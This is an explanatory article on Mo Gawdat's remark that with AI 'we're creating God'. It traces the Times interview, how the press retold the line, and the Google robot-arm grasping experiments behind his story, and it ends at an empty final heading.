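# Mo Gawdat's statement that with AI "we're creating God"

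## What Gawdat said in the 2021 interview

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian-born author, podcaster and former Google executive who has warned the public about artificial intelligence since 2021. In September of that year, he told Hugo Rifkind in an interview for The Times of London that with AI "we're creating God", and news sites, tabloids and podcasts have repeated the words ever since. Rifkind's profile, "Can this man save the world from artificial intelligence?", appeared on 29 September, a day or two before Gawdat's book *Scary Smart* went on sale. The New Zealand Herald ran a syndicated copy in full.

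The Times printed the sentence as "The reality is, we're creating God," with Rifkind's "he says" in the middle. The uncontracted "we are creating God" is a later change. *Fmr Google executive warns* (Israel365 News, 2021) printed the contracted form four days after the profile and credited The Times. The Israel365 article therefore confirms the newspaper's wording but isn't independent evidence of what Gawdat said.

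### Gawdat's career

Gawdat taught himself to program at 14, took a degree in civil engineering because his father told him to, and then spent some thirty years in technology companies, mostly on the commercial side. He worked for IBM, NCR and Microsoft before he joined Google in 2007, according to the host's introduction to *Scary Smart*, a 2022 webcast from the American property-finance company Walker & Dunlop. He told the permaculture teacher Morag Gamble, in her podcast episode *What Future with AI?*, that he was Google's vice-president for emerging markets for seven years. His job was to take Google to what the company called the "next four billion" people. He told Rifkind that hiring two salespeople in a country like Bangladesh would have been no use, because Google first had to get the internet economy going.

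He then spent five years as chief business officer of Google X, the laboratory for long-shot projects that Google founded in 2010 and now calls X. The lab worked on driverless cars, robots and giant balloons meant to provide internet access to rural areas. During those years his son Ali died at 21, after an operation for appendicitis went wrong, and Gawdat wrote *Solve for Happy* (2017) in his memory. The book presents an equation in which happiness depends on how closely events, as you perceive them, match your expectations of life. Info-Tech Research Group lists him more recently as chief AI officer at Flight Story, a media company.

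Gawdat's job at Google X was on the business side, and he did not design or study learning systems there. It gave him early access to AI developments, including a confidential briefing by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. He also learned how large companies decide what to build, so he is well qualified to explain why competitors will not stop. *Book review Scary Smart by Mo Gawdat*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes him as "well-positioned" to ask what would stop a far superior machine from swatting us, citing his title, his start-ups and his familiarity with big-concept forecasting, none of which is research experience.

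His technical history is sometimes inaccurate, too. He told Gamble that a machine has been world chess champion since 1989, and that AlphaGo Zero beat the human champion at Go before losing a thousand games to a successor, AlphaGo Master. But IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo Zero came after AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero won a hundred games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. People misremember things in conversation, and the corrections don't change his general point that these systems improved very fast. Still, he is an enthusiastic and well-connected observer of how AI works, and his forecasts need support beyond his job title.

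### Singularity and superintelligence

Rifkind summarizes Gawdat's message as the claim that we are about to reach "the singularity". Gawdat uses the word for the point at which machines become much smarter than people and nobody can predict what follows. AI Magazine (2023) reported that he compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary at which the laws of physics stop being much help. On the Walker & Dunlop webcast, he defined a singularity solely as a state in which "we do not know exactly what's going to happen". Rifkind defines it slightly differently, as the moment when AIs overtake humans as the smartest *conscious* beings on the planet, whereas neither of Gawdat's definitions includes consciousness.

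Gawdat repeats the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will be the smartest being on Earth by 2029 and a billion times smarter than people by 2045, though he prefers 2049 for the second date. People have used the word "singularity" for both milestones, so the date given for it varies. The hosts of the podcast How Do We Fix It? say he predicts it in less than ten years, while the IET's reviewer puts it in the middle of the century.

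A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, would bring this about. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* defines it as AI that "greatly surpasses humanity". Leonardo Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, traces the idea to the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that repeatedly upgrades its own equipment, each improvement making the next one easier, until it far surpasses its makers. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Gawdat made what sounds like the same remark to Gamble, that AI is the last human innovation, but he could not recall who had said it and left out the condition. The omission matters because he thinks the condition is impossible to meet. He likes to say that "the smartest hacker in the room" always gets through the defences.

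### The conversation with Rifkind

Rifkind opens with robot arms that Google was training to pick up children's toys, and later goes back to earlier events that delighted Gawdat. Google X had left a program to watch YouTube, and it started picking out cats without anyone asking it to. (Rifkind dates this to 2009, but Google had not yet founded the laboratory then, and its researchers published the experiment in 2012.) "I freaking loved it," Gawdat said. He was just as thrilled at the DeepMind briefing, where he learned that a program had taught itself to play Atari games. By his account, it played really well after four hours, was finding new strategies after five, and was the best player on the planet after six.

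Then one of the arms picked up a yellow ball, and soon all of them could do it. "It completely froze me," Gawdat told Rifkind. In Rifkind's paraphrase, he had seen the only way this could go. His statement that "we're creating God" comes next, without its own paragraph or a follow-up question.

Rifkind introduces the next part of Gawdat's argument with "Only it's worse than that." Gawdat said that every earlier technology magnified what people can do. For example, a person walks at 5 mph but can drive a car at 200. That is a fortyfold increase. He said AI will magnify humanity a millionfold or a billionfold, though he did not say what quantity would grow by that much, and that it will also be autonomous. The autonomy matters more to his argument, because a car, however fast, goes where the driver points it. In context, then, the God sentence is shorthand for very great power that no human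 steers. Rifkind did not ask what sort of God Gawdat had in mind, and they did not discuss worship or whether the AI would be good.

Gawdat also argued that nobody can stop this. Rifkind retells an example from the book, in which a woman designs an Audi online, decides to think about it for a day or two, and within moments sees advertisements for a near-identical BMW. No human could have placed those advertisements so quickly. Science, the military and the stock market face the same pressure to build systems that act faster than people, so Gawdat believed superintelligence would come.

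Rifkind, who had studied philosophy, pressed hardest on whether such machines would be alive or just very complicated boxes. Gawdat named autonomy, resourcefulness and free will as marks of a sentient being and said that AI displays them all. Rifkind objected that living things also feel pleasure and play. Gawdat answered that AI is the top player on the planet, champion at Jeopardy! and at Atari. This is a weak reply because winning a game only shows skill, and Rifkind had asked whether AI could enjoy playing.

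The conversation then turned to trees, which Gawdat believes are conscious, and pebbles, which he said are conscious of gravity. Rifkind had come to like him very much (they had just been talking about how it felt to see the bodies of Gawdat's son and Rifkind's mother) but still judged this to be "sort of bollocks". A pebble falls without knowing that it is falling. Rifkind then set the question aside, reasoning that AI will behave as if it were conscious and so might as well be. That seems right when the concern is danger. But Gawdat was also saying that people treat AI immorally, and whether a machine can be wronged seems to depend on whether it feels anything.

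Gawdat spent a good part of the interview on a moral complaint, which he based on a comparison between AI and children. He had watched the robot arms learn in weeks what he said takes a child two years, and it struck him that they were very fast children and were observing us. He described an innocent child whose parents teach it "selling, gambling, spying and killing", which he called the four top uses of AI, though he gave no figures for the ranking. He said machines brought up that way would turn into "absolute supervillains", whereas the same child could have been an artist or "an amazing being that saves us all".

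He meant the comparison warmly. While writing the book, he had realised that he felt love for AI, "true, parently love". He explained this to Rifkind by talking about Ali, whose lack of interest in worldly success used to annoy him, and his daughter Aya, who had been a difficult teenager. He said that a parent sets rules, but the love does not depend on them. He also finds the machines cute, which would be hard to guess from the God line alone.

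Gawdat argued that if AI learns from watching people, people should behave better in front of it, especially on social media. He gave the example of a Donald Trump tweet that sets off 30,000 pieces of hate speech as followers and opponents attack each other. He said this has to stop, and he thought it could. Rifkind quotes a line from the book, "Yes! You can save our world!"

Rifkind came away "half-convinced", believing in the threat but not in the cure. He had a good reason for his doubt. Gawdat had already ruled out that the few thousand people who direct the use of AI, from advertisers to generals, would change course, so Rifkind asked why it should be easier to change everybody else. "It's not," Gawdat said. "But it is the only way." Gawdat thereby conceded the objection, and his hopeful ending rests on the need for people to behave differently, with no evidence that they will. Rifkind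 still closes the profile kindly, with the thought that a man who lost a child now sees children everywhere.

### The phrase in *Scary Smart* and in other interviews

Gawdat does not seem to have usually described building AI as "creating God" in 2021. The phrase does not appear in *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, a long extract from *Scary Smart* that his publisher, Pan Macmillan, put online. In the extract, he writes that we should prepare machines with "superior intelligence" for the world the way we prepare our children.

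The statement is also missing from the passages that readers have picked out in Goodreads' *Scary Smart Quotes*. In the closest passage there, Gawdat quotes the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who imagines humanity splitting into "cosmists", who want to build "godlike, massively intelligent machines", and "terrans", who fear them. De Garis says the project will be almost a religion for the cosmists, and he finds that frightening.

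*Ex-Google Exec*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, treats the God line as a symptom of Silicon Valley atheism. It reproduces a passage in which Gawdat asks how one might persuade a "superbeing" not to squash a fly. It also quotes him likening AI to an "alien being, endowed with superpowers". This is probably Superman, whose story Gawdat told Gamble he uses in the book. As he tells it, the child arrives with his powers, and the family that raises him determines whether he becomes a hero or a villain. An extract and a few quotations cannot prove that the God phrase occurs nowhere in the book, but they suggest that he turned to other images first.

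The interviews he gave around the launch support the same conclusion. In Gamble's interview, recorded shortly before publication, Gawdat says "We have found a way to create life" and promises a utopia by 2055. The only figure he calls a God there is Kurzweil, for his skill at predicting technology. On the Walker & Dunlop webcast the following year, he calls AI "some form of a life, a sentient being". Other hosts advertised their episodes with his remarks on parenting or on AI as the real pandemic. The published description of DLA Piper's *Part 1* (2021), a law firm's podcast from the week before the Times profile, does not mention God. Neither do the descriptions of The Indigo Podcast's *Mo Gawdat on Scary Smart* (2021), released the day before the profile, and his appearance on Talks at Google (2022).

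The one clear exception is an undated interview about the book, in which the host of the website Thought Economics asked him whether we need AI in the way we might need a God. Gawdat replied that he had once upset a few people by saying that in creating AI "we were creating a God". He may have meant the Times interview or some other occasion, but he acknowledged making the remark, and this is the best confirmation that Rifkind reported him fairly. He explained that a superintelligence would perform "godlike feats", such as making an object appear out of thin air. For anyone who believes in God, he said, "that God still exists on top of AI".

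## How the line was repeated and changed

The news sites that picked up the God line in autumn 2021 mostly quoted it correctly. They were less careful in reporting who was creating God and what had frightened Gawdat, and several left out what he wanted people to do about it. Since then the line itself seems to have become rare, while stories in which a former Google executive warns about AI have become regular news.

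### The first retellings

Several early versions come from one short article, not from the Times profile itself. Robitzki's *Former Google Exec Warns That AI Researchers Are "Creating God"* condensed the profile for the American technology site Futurism. He wrote that the Google X team was building arms "capable of finding and picking up a small ball", a phrase that is not in the profile. The same phrase appears in the Israel365 News article of 3 October, so Robitzki's version was probably out by then.

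NoypiGeeks, a Philippine technology site, named Futurism as its source. Lifewire's *Artificial intelligence isn't taking over anytime soon, right?* repeats Robitzki's description of the arm almost word for word. Stealth Optional's *AI researchers are "creating God" says scared Ex-Google exec* evidently draws on the Times, because it also mentions the yellow ball and the arms learning to pick up children's toys. But it shares Futurism's phrase "AI researchers" and its comparison with Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films. The New American got the line separately, from a Substack newsletter by the writer Joe Allen.

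The versions differ most on three points:

| Version | Who is creating God | What the arm did with the ball | AI as a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifkind | "We" | "Showed it proudly to the camera" | Central |
| Robitzki | "AI researchers" in the headline, "AI developers" in the caption, "we" in the quotation | Held it up to the researchers, as if "showing off" | Left out |
| Israel365 News | "We" | Held it up to view, as if showing off | Kept |
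| Stealth Optional | "AI researchers" in the headline, "we" in the quotation | "Showed it off to the camera" | Kept |
| NoypiGeeks | "AI developers at X" | Showed it off "in a flaunting manner" | Left out |
| Lifewire | No God line | Made a "taunting gesture" | Left out |
| The New American | "We" in the quotation; in the headline, AI "will become" God | No ball | Kept in part |

Gawdat's "we" almost certainly meant humanity. His next remark to Rifkind was about "every technology we have ever built", including the car, which Google's engineers did not invent. The change to "AI researchers" is understandable, since a headline needs a subject and researchers do build the systems. But it obscures his argument that everyone has to behave better because AI learns from everyone, and it implies that ordinary readers can't influence the result.

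Robitzki also joined two remarks that are thirteen paragraphs apart in the profile. Near the beginning, Gawdat says "this is really scary" and immediately explains why with the comparison to children, adding that "we suck". "It completely froze me" comes much later, just before the God line. Robitzki ran the first remark into the second, added the God line, and cut the explanation. The quoted words are all genuine and all concern the robot arms, but the editing changes the reason for Gawdat's fear. In the profile, he is frightened that machines are learning so quickly from people who set a bad example, while in Futurism's version he is frightened because a machine showed off and is on its way to becoming a god. Robitzki, who objected that such talk distracts from harms AI already does, then summed up Gawdat's view as the "birth of a vengeful god", though "vengeful" was Robitzki's word.

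The descriptions of the gesture grew more hostile as the story was repeated. Even "proudly" is Rifkind's description and not a quotation from Gawdat, though it suits a story about children. "Flaunting" is less friendly, and "taunting" suggests an opponent. The most important technical detail in the profile is that one arm succeeds and the next day all of them can do it, but Robitzki mentioned only the first arm, and NoypiGeeks turned his "one arm" into a "one-arm robot". Lifewire also reported that the developers at Google X "had a fright", while in the profile only Gawdat does. This change makes the story more alarming than it should be, because engineers scared by their own robot would be better witnesses than an executive who walked past it every day.

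Lifewire asked two specialists what they thought. Sean O'Brien, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, called AI "woefully inadequate in many domains" and the singularity "a fantasy" based on mistakes about body and mind. He accepted that machines could surpass people in many areas, as a pocket calculator already does at arithmetic. Lian Jye Su, an AI analyst, was less dismissive. He thought the singularity was one or two generations of hardware and software away, and that even then developers would have to give an AI complete authority, with no checks and no kill switch. He was doubtful mainly because most AI systems could do only a single task. That was a fair objection in 2021, but general-purpose models have since made it outdated. Neither man discussed what machines might learn from human behaviour, and Lifewire's account of Gawdat's views gave them no reason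 to.

Israel365 News kept the reference to children but introduced errors of its own. Gawdat told Rifkind that Google had had the arms "for weeks", but Israel365 printed "for a week", which makes the machines look several times faster. It inserted "It completely froze me" into the middle of the earlier quotation, as though he had said it all at once. It also quoted him as saying "The singularity is approaching", but that sentence isn't in the profile, and only Rifkind uses the word "singularity" there.

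Stealth Optional's article was faithful apart from a few slips. It said Gawdat had seen the Atari program at DeepMind, when he had only attended a briefing about it, and that the YouTube program was "caught watching cat videos", which suggests it was neglecting its task. But it ended by describing people as the parents and AI as the child, and included the book's promise that this could "save our world". Readers would still get a fair idea of what Gawdat was recommending, despite the headline.

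### Religious versions

Religious outlets took more interest in the word "God" than technology sites did. Israel365 News placed the Genesis verse about making man in God's image above its article and interviewed Rabbi Michael Laitman, who teaches Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. Laitman compared AI to the Tower of Babel, whose builders, he said, "wanted to take the place of God". The article also mentioned Way of the Future, a church for which the self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski filed papers in 2015. Its purpose was to develop and worship a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Gawdat has not proposed anything like this, and Israel365 said he has written about his own belief in one God.

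The New American's article, through Allen, presents Gawdat as part of a "Cult of the Singularity" whose members hold that God does not exist yet. Allen also says Gawdat contends that the new God will be a reflection of ourselves, which fairly summarizes his point about bad examples, though in grander language. The headline ties the God line to 2049, but Gawdat gave that date for machines a billion times smarter than people, not for God.

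In one quotation, The New American put an ellipsis between Gawdat's remark about what people teach an innocent child and his prediction of supervillains. The omitted words raise the possibility that the child might turn out well. Allen says elsewhere in the article that the machine could be humanity's saviour, but the article leaves out Gawdat's own version of that hope and his advice.

Singh's opinion piece *Will AI become God?*, on the Sikh news site Asia Samachar, drew a similar theme from the book. It did not quote the line but suggested that AI might become a new God, "all-knowing, all-powerful, all-loving". The profile had not said what this God would be like, so each writer could imagine it differently. Robitzki described a vengeful God, and The New American worried that its God might not be benevolent.

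### Impact Theory's "new God"

The best-known later appearance of the theme is in a podcast title. Tom Bilyeu, the American host of Impact Theory, had Gawdat on the show in June 2023 for a two-part episode called "Megathreat", and again for *AI Is Creating a New God*, released on 8 and 10 April 2025. The full title ends with "And We're Not Ready". Read literally, it makes AI the creator of the God, whereas in the 2021 statement people were the creators and AI was the God. The difference is probably just loose wording.

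The show notes do not develop the idea, and neither part's list of topics has an entry on God or religion. The first list begins with "Introduction to AI as the Genie" and goes on to jobs, human purpose and the concentration of wealth and power. A genie is a more modest comparison than a god because it serves whoever holds the lamp, which suits a conversation about who will own the machines. For the second part, Impact Theory lists an "Implied Cold War" between the United States and China, AI as a solution to economic and social problems, and the education of the next generation.

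What appears to be the same conversation also circulates as a video under a different title, which promises to explain how AI will "END The Middle Class Forever". Summify's *FINAL WARNING*, a machine-written summary of the video, does not mention God. It closely matches the show notes, with the same short-term dystopia, the same acronym for the parts of life that AI will disrupt (FACE, for freedom, accountability, connection and economics), and the same rivalry with China. In the summary, Gawdat compares the owners of AI platforms to landlords who own the "intelligence soil", and expects the first trillionaires before the 2030s.

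Gawdat may have said "God" in the interview even though the summary omits it. But there is no good evidence that he did, so the title should be treated as Impact Theory's wording and not as a second statement by him. The same interview could evidently carry a headline about God or one about the middle class, depending on which was more likely to attract an audience.

A transcription error could easily produce a false quotation about God. The published transcript of a 2025 Info-Tech Research Group podcast has Gawdat saying of intelligence, "You apply it for God, and you get total abundance." He surely said "good", since the next sentence begins "You apply it for evil" and he had just explained that intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself.

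### Other warnings from the "ex-Google executive"

Searches by name found no story in the Sun, the Daily Express or the Daily Mail that quotes the God line. The popular coverage of Gawdat that is easy to find is about his other warnings, and nearly all of it comes from podcasts.

In May 2023 the New York Post reported that AI might come to see people as "scum" and build killing machines like those in the film *I, Robot*. The story, which the American broadcaster Glenn Beck also circulated, came from an episode of the Secret Leaders podcast. The quotations partly support the headline. Gawdat rated the chance that AI would think of us as scum today as "very high", but called the killer-robot scenario "a bit far away".

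The news-agency story in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Artificial intelligence is likely to think of the human race as "scum"* (2023), has a sentence that the Post's story lacks. In it, Gawdat said AI would have a low opinion of us because we behave badly in public and because AI is "not intelligent enough to see beyond the obvious". The second reason makes the remark partly reassuring, since it implies that a smarter machine would think better of people. The agency also kept his statement that "It is humanity which is the threat", while the Post opened with the machines.

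Coverage of Gawdat's appearance on The Diary of a CEO, Steven Bartlett's interview podcast, lasted longer. Fortune's *The former chief business officer at Google's moonshot division* (2023) reported on 1 June that he considered the need for regulation "beyond an emergency". Fortune also quoted him as saying "I'm not afraid of the machines." He feared what people would do with them, and gave the example of a Snapchat influencer who made $71,610 in a week from an AI copy of herself that customers could pay to talk to. Nearly three weeks later, Palmer (2023), in *Hold off from having kids* for Euronews, reported his advice on the same podcast that people without children should wait to have any. She called it a "terrifying warning". Both stories reported his remarks accurately, but someone who read only the first would have a very different idea of his mood from someone who read only the second.

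The pattern was even clearer in August 2025, when he returned to Bartlett's show. Burleigh's Fortune story, *AI is gutting workforces* (2025), led with jobs and quoted his view that the idea of AI creating new ones is "100% crap". He expected even incompetent chief executives to lose their jobs. Futurism covered the same interview, and Tangermann's headline, *Former Google Exec Warns That If You Have a Good Job Now*, began with the same five words Robitzki had used four years earlier. Gawdat had predicted 12 to 15 years of dystopia, but Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* and LADbible's *Former Google executive issues bleak warning for next '15 years of dystopia'* (2025) gave only the higher figure.

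Gawdat is partly responsible for this treatment. He keeps giving long interviews in vivid language, and he often has something to promote. In 2021 he was promoting his book *Scary Smart*, and in 2025, as Tangermann pointed out, a three-person AI start-up. When he returned to Bartlett's show in June 2026, the notes for The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026) advertised a book due that October. This helps explain why his warnings come in clusters, though it doesn't make them wrong.

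Some of these stories have also entered a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The database collects news reports of AI incidents, which have caused harm, and AI hazards, which plausibly could. OECD's *AI Expert Mo Gawdat Warns Against Having Children Due to AI Risks* (2023) lists the advice about children as a hazard, while noting that "no actual incident or harm has occurred". OECD's *Ex-Google X Executive Warns of Imminent Global Disruption from AI* (2026) does the same with a forecast of mass job losses. The database's summaries are AI-generated, and the OECD states that they are not its official views. Even so, a count of the hazards in the database would include an opinion Gawdat gave on a podcast as well as real malfunctions.

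The 2026 entry is also hard to reconcile with Gawdat's other statements at the time. The OECD's summary says he warned that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most mental work, "could arrive by 2027". In the podcast notes, dated one day earlier, he argues that it has already arrived. The two accounts may come from different interviews.

### Changes to his job title

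Gawdat's title at Google X has changed in the retellings more than his words have. Many outlets, including the New York Post, reported it correctly. Israel365 News wrote that he "ran Google X", the Jamaica Gleaner called him Google X's "former boss", and Info-Tech Research Group introduced him as the former head of Google X. A post on the blog Tech Review by Sai, *Google's Former Egyptian AI Expert Warns of Impending Disaster* (2023), called him "the former CEO of Google". The anonymous blogger also spelled his surname Jawdat, Gavdat and Javdat, which suggests that the text was machine-translated.

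A smaller change was to Gawdat's job title. In 2025 both Tangermann and a photo caption in Burleigh's story called him the former chief business officer of Google, not Google X. Google had its own chief business officer, who was responsible for the advertising sales that pay for everything else, and Gawdat never held that job. The mistake is natural, but it turns a business executive at an experimental laboratory into a top executive of one of the world's largest companies.

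Only Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial intelligence will overwhelm us!* (2025) understated his position, calling him a former Google X "sales director". That title is too low, but it is closer to the kind of work he did than "AI expert", the label that Euronews and the OECD chose. Bartlett's podcast went further in 2026 and billed him as a "Tech Whistleblower". A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing that an organisation has kept hidden. Gawdat had left Google years before, and the programme notes describe forecasts and advice but mention no hidden wrongdoing.

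## The robot arms behind the statement

Gawdat's own account of the robot arms has also changed over the years, though less than the press versions. He describes an arm farm, a group of robot arms that practise picking up objects and pool what they learn, and credits it with changing his mind about AI. In every version, one arm lifts a yellow ball after weeks of failure and soon all the arms can do it, but the versions differ on how soon.

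### The versions of the story

Gawdat told the story at length in Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, his 2023 interview with Steven Bartlett. A car-factory robot, he explained, is "a high precision machine" that cannot pick up a metal sheet if the sheet has moved slightly. Google wanted robots that could cope with such changes, so engineers put a basket of toys in front of each arm and let it try. The arms were one floor below Gawdat's office, and he would walk by thinking it would not work. After lunch one Friday, he saw an arm come up with a soft yellow ball. He joked that they had spent millions of dollars on a yellow ball. On Monday morning, every arm was picking up every yellow ball.

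In Young and Profiting's *Mo Gawdat*, another 2023 podcast, he added that a "funny programmer" had chosen the toys and that he made his joke to the team running the experiment, who smiled and nodded. The timing differs from the Times version:

| Account | First success | All arms pick up the ball | Arms pick up anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifkind, 2021 | "One day", after weeks of failure | The next day | Two days after that |
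| Diary of a CEO, 2023 | Friday after lunch | Monday morning | Not mentioned in the story |
| Young and Profiting, 2023 | Friday evening, several weeks in | Monday morning | "A couple of weeks later" |

In the profile, the arms therefore take three days to go from picking up one ball to picking up everything, compared with more than two weeks on Young and Profiting. The profile gives the timetable in Rifkind's words, so he may have shortened it. Small differences like these are normal when someone tells a story from memory, but speed is the main thing Gawdat wants people to take from this story.

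He has also come to describe it as more important in his own life. When Bartlett suggested that he must have celebrated, Gawdat corrected him: "This is when I decided to leave." Rifkind's profile does not connect the ball with Gawdat's departure. In June 2026, back on Bartlett's show, Gawdat dated the event to 2016.

### The experiment he probably saw

Gawdat names no paper, but Google published a very similar experiment in March 2016. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) used between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time to collect over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months.

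The authors worked for Google, not specifically for Google X. However, in *Deep Learning for Robots*, a post on Google's research blog, Levine (2016) thanked colleagues at X for their help. In *Inside Robotics at X*, Brøndmo (2017), X's chief robot officer, wrote that X had a "one-of-a-kind lab of manipulation arms" and worked closely with Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group.

The toys don't quite match, because Levine and colleagues describe their objects as common household and office items. But Brøndmo (2021), in *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab*, recalled that in 2016 his team's industrial robots learned to grasp "toys, keys and everyday household items". He said it took the equivalent of four months for one robot to reach a 75% success rate. Levine's blog post gives the practice time as about 3,000 robot-hours, which is 125 days, or roughly four months. Brøndmo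 and Levine were very probably describing the same work.

The match is likely but not certain, because Levine and colleagues do not mention a yellow ball and Google ran other arm farms. A later version of *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* adds a second experiment, in which eight robots of a different type made over 900,000 grasp attempts.

### How the arms learned

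Each arm had a two-finger gripper and a camera pointed over its shoulder into a bin of objects. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numbers to fit examples, received the camera image and a possible gripper movement. It estimated the probability that the gripper would pick something up if it made that movement and then closed its fingers. Levine and colleagues write this estimate as g(I, v), where I is the image and v is the movement.

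To choose a movement, the software generated 64 candidates at random, kept the six with the highest estimates, and generated 64 more that resembled those six. After three such rounds the arm started on the best movement found. The software repeated the calculation two to five times a second, so the arm could correct itself if an object rolled away. The gripper closed once the estimate for closing the fingers where they were was at least 90% of the estimate for the best movement.

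The computer then scored the attempt. If the fingers had stopped more than a centimetre apart, they were holding something. This test missed thin objects, so the arm also dropped whatever it was holding, and the computer compared pictures of the bin from before and after. If the pictures differed, the grasp had succeeded. The researchers only switched the system on and changed the objects.

At first the arms moved at random. The researchers pooled the images, movements and scores from all the arms, trained a single network on them, and ran it on every arm. Any improvement to the network therefore reached all the arms at once, without the others watching or copying the successful one, which explains the part of Gawdat's story that sounds uncanny.

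### A sudden jump or gradual progress

Levine and colleagues also checked how much practice the system needed. They trained separate networks on roughly the first eighth, quarter and half of the attempts, and tested them on objects that the arms had never handled. In each test an arm had 30 attempts at emptying a bin, and the researchers ran the test four times:

| Attempts used for training | Failure rate |
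|---|---|
| None (random movements) | 72.5% |
| About an eighth | 47.5% |
| About a quarter | 36.7% |
| About half | 25.0% |
| All | 17.5% |

These percentages are rough because each comes from only 120 attempts, but the failure rate falls steadily, with no sudden jump from useless to competent. For comparison, a hand-designed system failed 50.8% of the time, and a version of the learned system that looked once and then reached without correcting its movement failed 33.7%.

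Gawdat could still have seen a sudden change over a weekend. According to Levine's blog post, the researchers retrained the network each day and put it on the robots the next day, but according to the paper, they updated it only four times in two months. If the paper's figure is right, each update gave the robots the benefit of many days of practice at once. Someone who walked past on Friday and again on Monday might well have found every arm better, even though the data behind the improvement had built up slowly.

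The weeks of failure are harder to reconcile with the paper. Even random movements succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the objects. The arms made 800,000 attempts in 3,000 robot-hours, or about one every 13 seconds per arm, so even at the lowest rate an arm would have picked something up every two or three minutes. Gawdat told Bartlett that the first yellow ball was a coincidence, because "if you keep trying a million times, one time it will be right". He was right that early successes came by chance, but they were common. The yellow ball may have been the first success he saw, or he may be remembering an earlier stage of the work.

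After two months, the arms still failed on about one attempt in six with new objects, so they could not "pick up anything at all", contrary to the profile. Levine and colleagues expected the system to do poorly on shelves or in narrow spaces, because it had practised only on flat surfaces. Further progress took more long runs of practice. Google Research's *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes a later project in which seven robots made over 580,000 attempts across four months. Bai (2019), in *Learning to Grasp Using Simulation*, a set of slides from X, reports a resulting rise in the success rate from 78% to 96%. This improvement came years after the weekend in Gawdat's story.

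### Why the arm showed the ball to the camera

Gawdat's 2023 accounts explain why the arm showed the ball to the camera, which the profile says it did "proudly". He told Bartlett that the arms would "attempt to pick something, fail, show the arm to the camera", and on Young and Profiting he explained that this was how the system registered that a movement had not worked. The arms held up empty grippers hundreds of times a day, so holding one up with a ball in it was not a display of pride.

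The 2016 paper describes a slightly different routine, in which the arm moved *out* of the camera's view so that the computer could photograph the bin. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *End-to-End Learning of Semantic Grasping* (Jang, Vijayanarasimhan and colleagues, 2017), is a closer match. The researchers wanted eight arms to pick up whatever kind of object a person asked for, such as a spoon or a stapler. To teach the system what each object was, they programmed the arms to lift it close to the camera for a close-up, in what they called the "present" pose. Online workers labelled 20,000 of these pictures, and a network trained on those labels then labelled 300,000 more.

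Gawdat may have merged the two experiments in his memory. In both, though, engineers programmed the lifting movement, so the arms did not learn the gesture that looks most like a child's. The mistake is easy to make, since Jang and colleagues themselves compared the pose to the way children pick up objects to examine them.

### What the story supports

Gawdat's central observation is correct. "We really did not tell it how to pick the yellow ball," he said to Bartlett, and the researchers also found this striking. Their system learned to grip sponges and paper tissues by pushing one finger into the middle, and hard objects by putting a finger on either side. Nobody had programmed it to treat them differently. People chose the arms' task, defined success and allowed only grasps from above, but the system found its own methods within those limits.

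The comparison with children also has some basis. Levine wrote that a child can grasp objects reliably after one year and needs about four years to master more precise grips, so Gawdat's figure of two years is reasonable. His comparison works as a description of trial and error, and of how quickly several machines can learn by sharing experience. It supports his conclusion in the profile much less well, that the machines are "observing us" and that our bad behaviour will shape them. The arms' training data contained pictures of objects in bins, gripper movements and their results, but no human conduct to imitate. Gawdat's worry suits chatbots far better, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

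Gawdat also inferred that the arms were sentient, telling Bartlett that because nobody had instructed them, "you suddenly realize there is a sentience to them". But the lack of instructions only shows that the programmers did not write the solution themselves. The network estimated the chance of a successful grasp, which it could do without feeling anything. On Young and Profiting, Gawdat offered some looser tests of sentience, such as having a beginning and a possible end, sensing the world and affecting it, all of which a thermostat passes. He acknowledged there that many people disagree with him, and said only that AI is "almost sentient".

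### Cats, Atari and Jeopardy!

Gawdat's other examples in the Times interview are also real achievements that he overstates. In the cat experiment, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford University trained a network on ten million still images from YouTube videos without telling it what any of them showed. The profile wrongly dates this to early 2009, and the mistake was probably Gawdat's, since he gave the same date on Young and Profiting. The researchers tested parts of the network with pictures they had already sorted, and found one part that responded strongly to cat faces and others that responded to human faces and bodies. The machine did not report this itself, as Gawdat implies when he says it "came back and said, I found something". Nor could it find "every cat on YouTube", as he claimed, since it told cats from other images with about 75% accuracy. But he is right that the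 network learned to detect cats without anyone telling it what a cat was.

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built the Atari program and published their first results in 2013. It learned seven games from the screen images and the score. It outscored an expert human player on three of them but was far behind on several others, including Space Invaders, so it was not "the best player on the planet". Gawdat may have seen a demonstration of one of its best games. His claim was closer to the truth by the time he spoke to Rifkind, because in 2020 a later DeepMind program beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common test set.

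The Jeopardy! champion was Watson, a question-answering system from IBM that beat two of the quiz show's most successful contestants in 2011. Watson and DeepMind's Atari program could not do each other's tasks, but Gawdat told Rifkind that "AI" was the world champion at both, as if they were one system. He was more careful with Bartlett two years later, saying that most AI until then had been "highly specialized in one thing and one thing only".

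## What "God" means here and whether the argument holds

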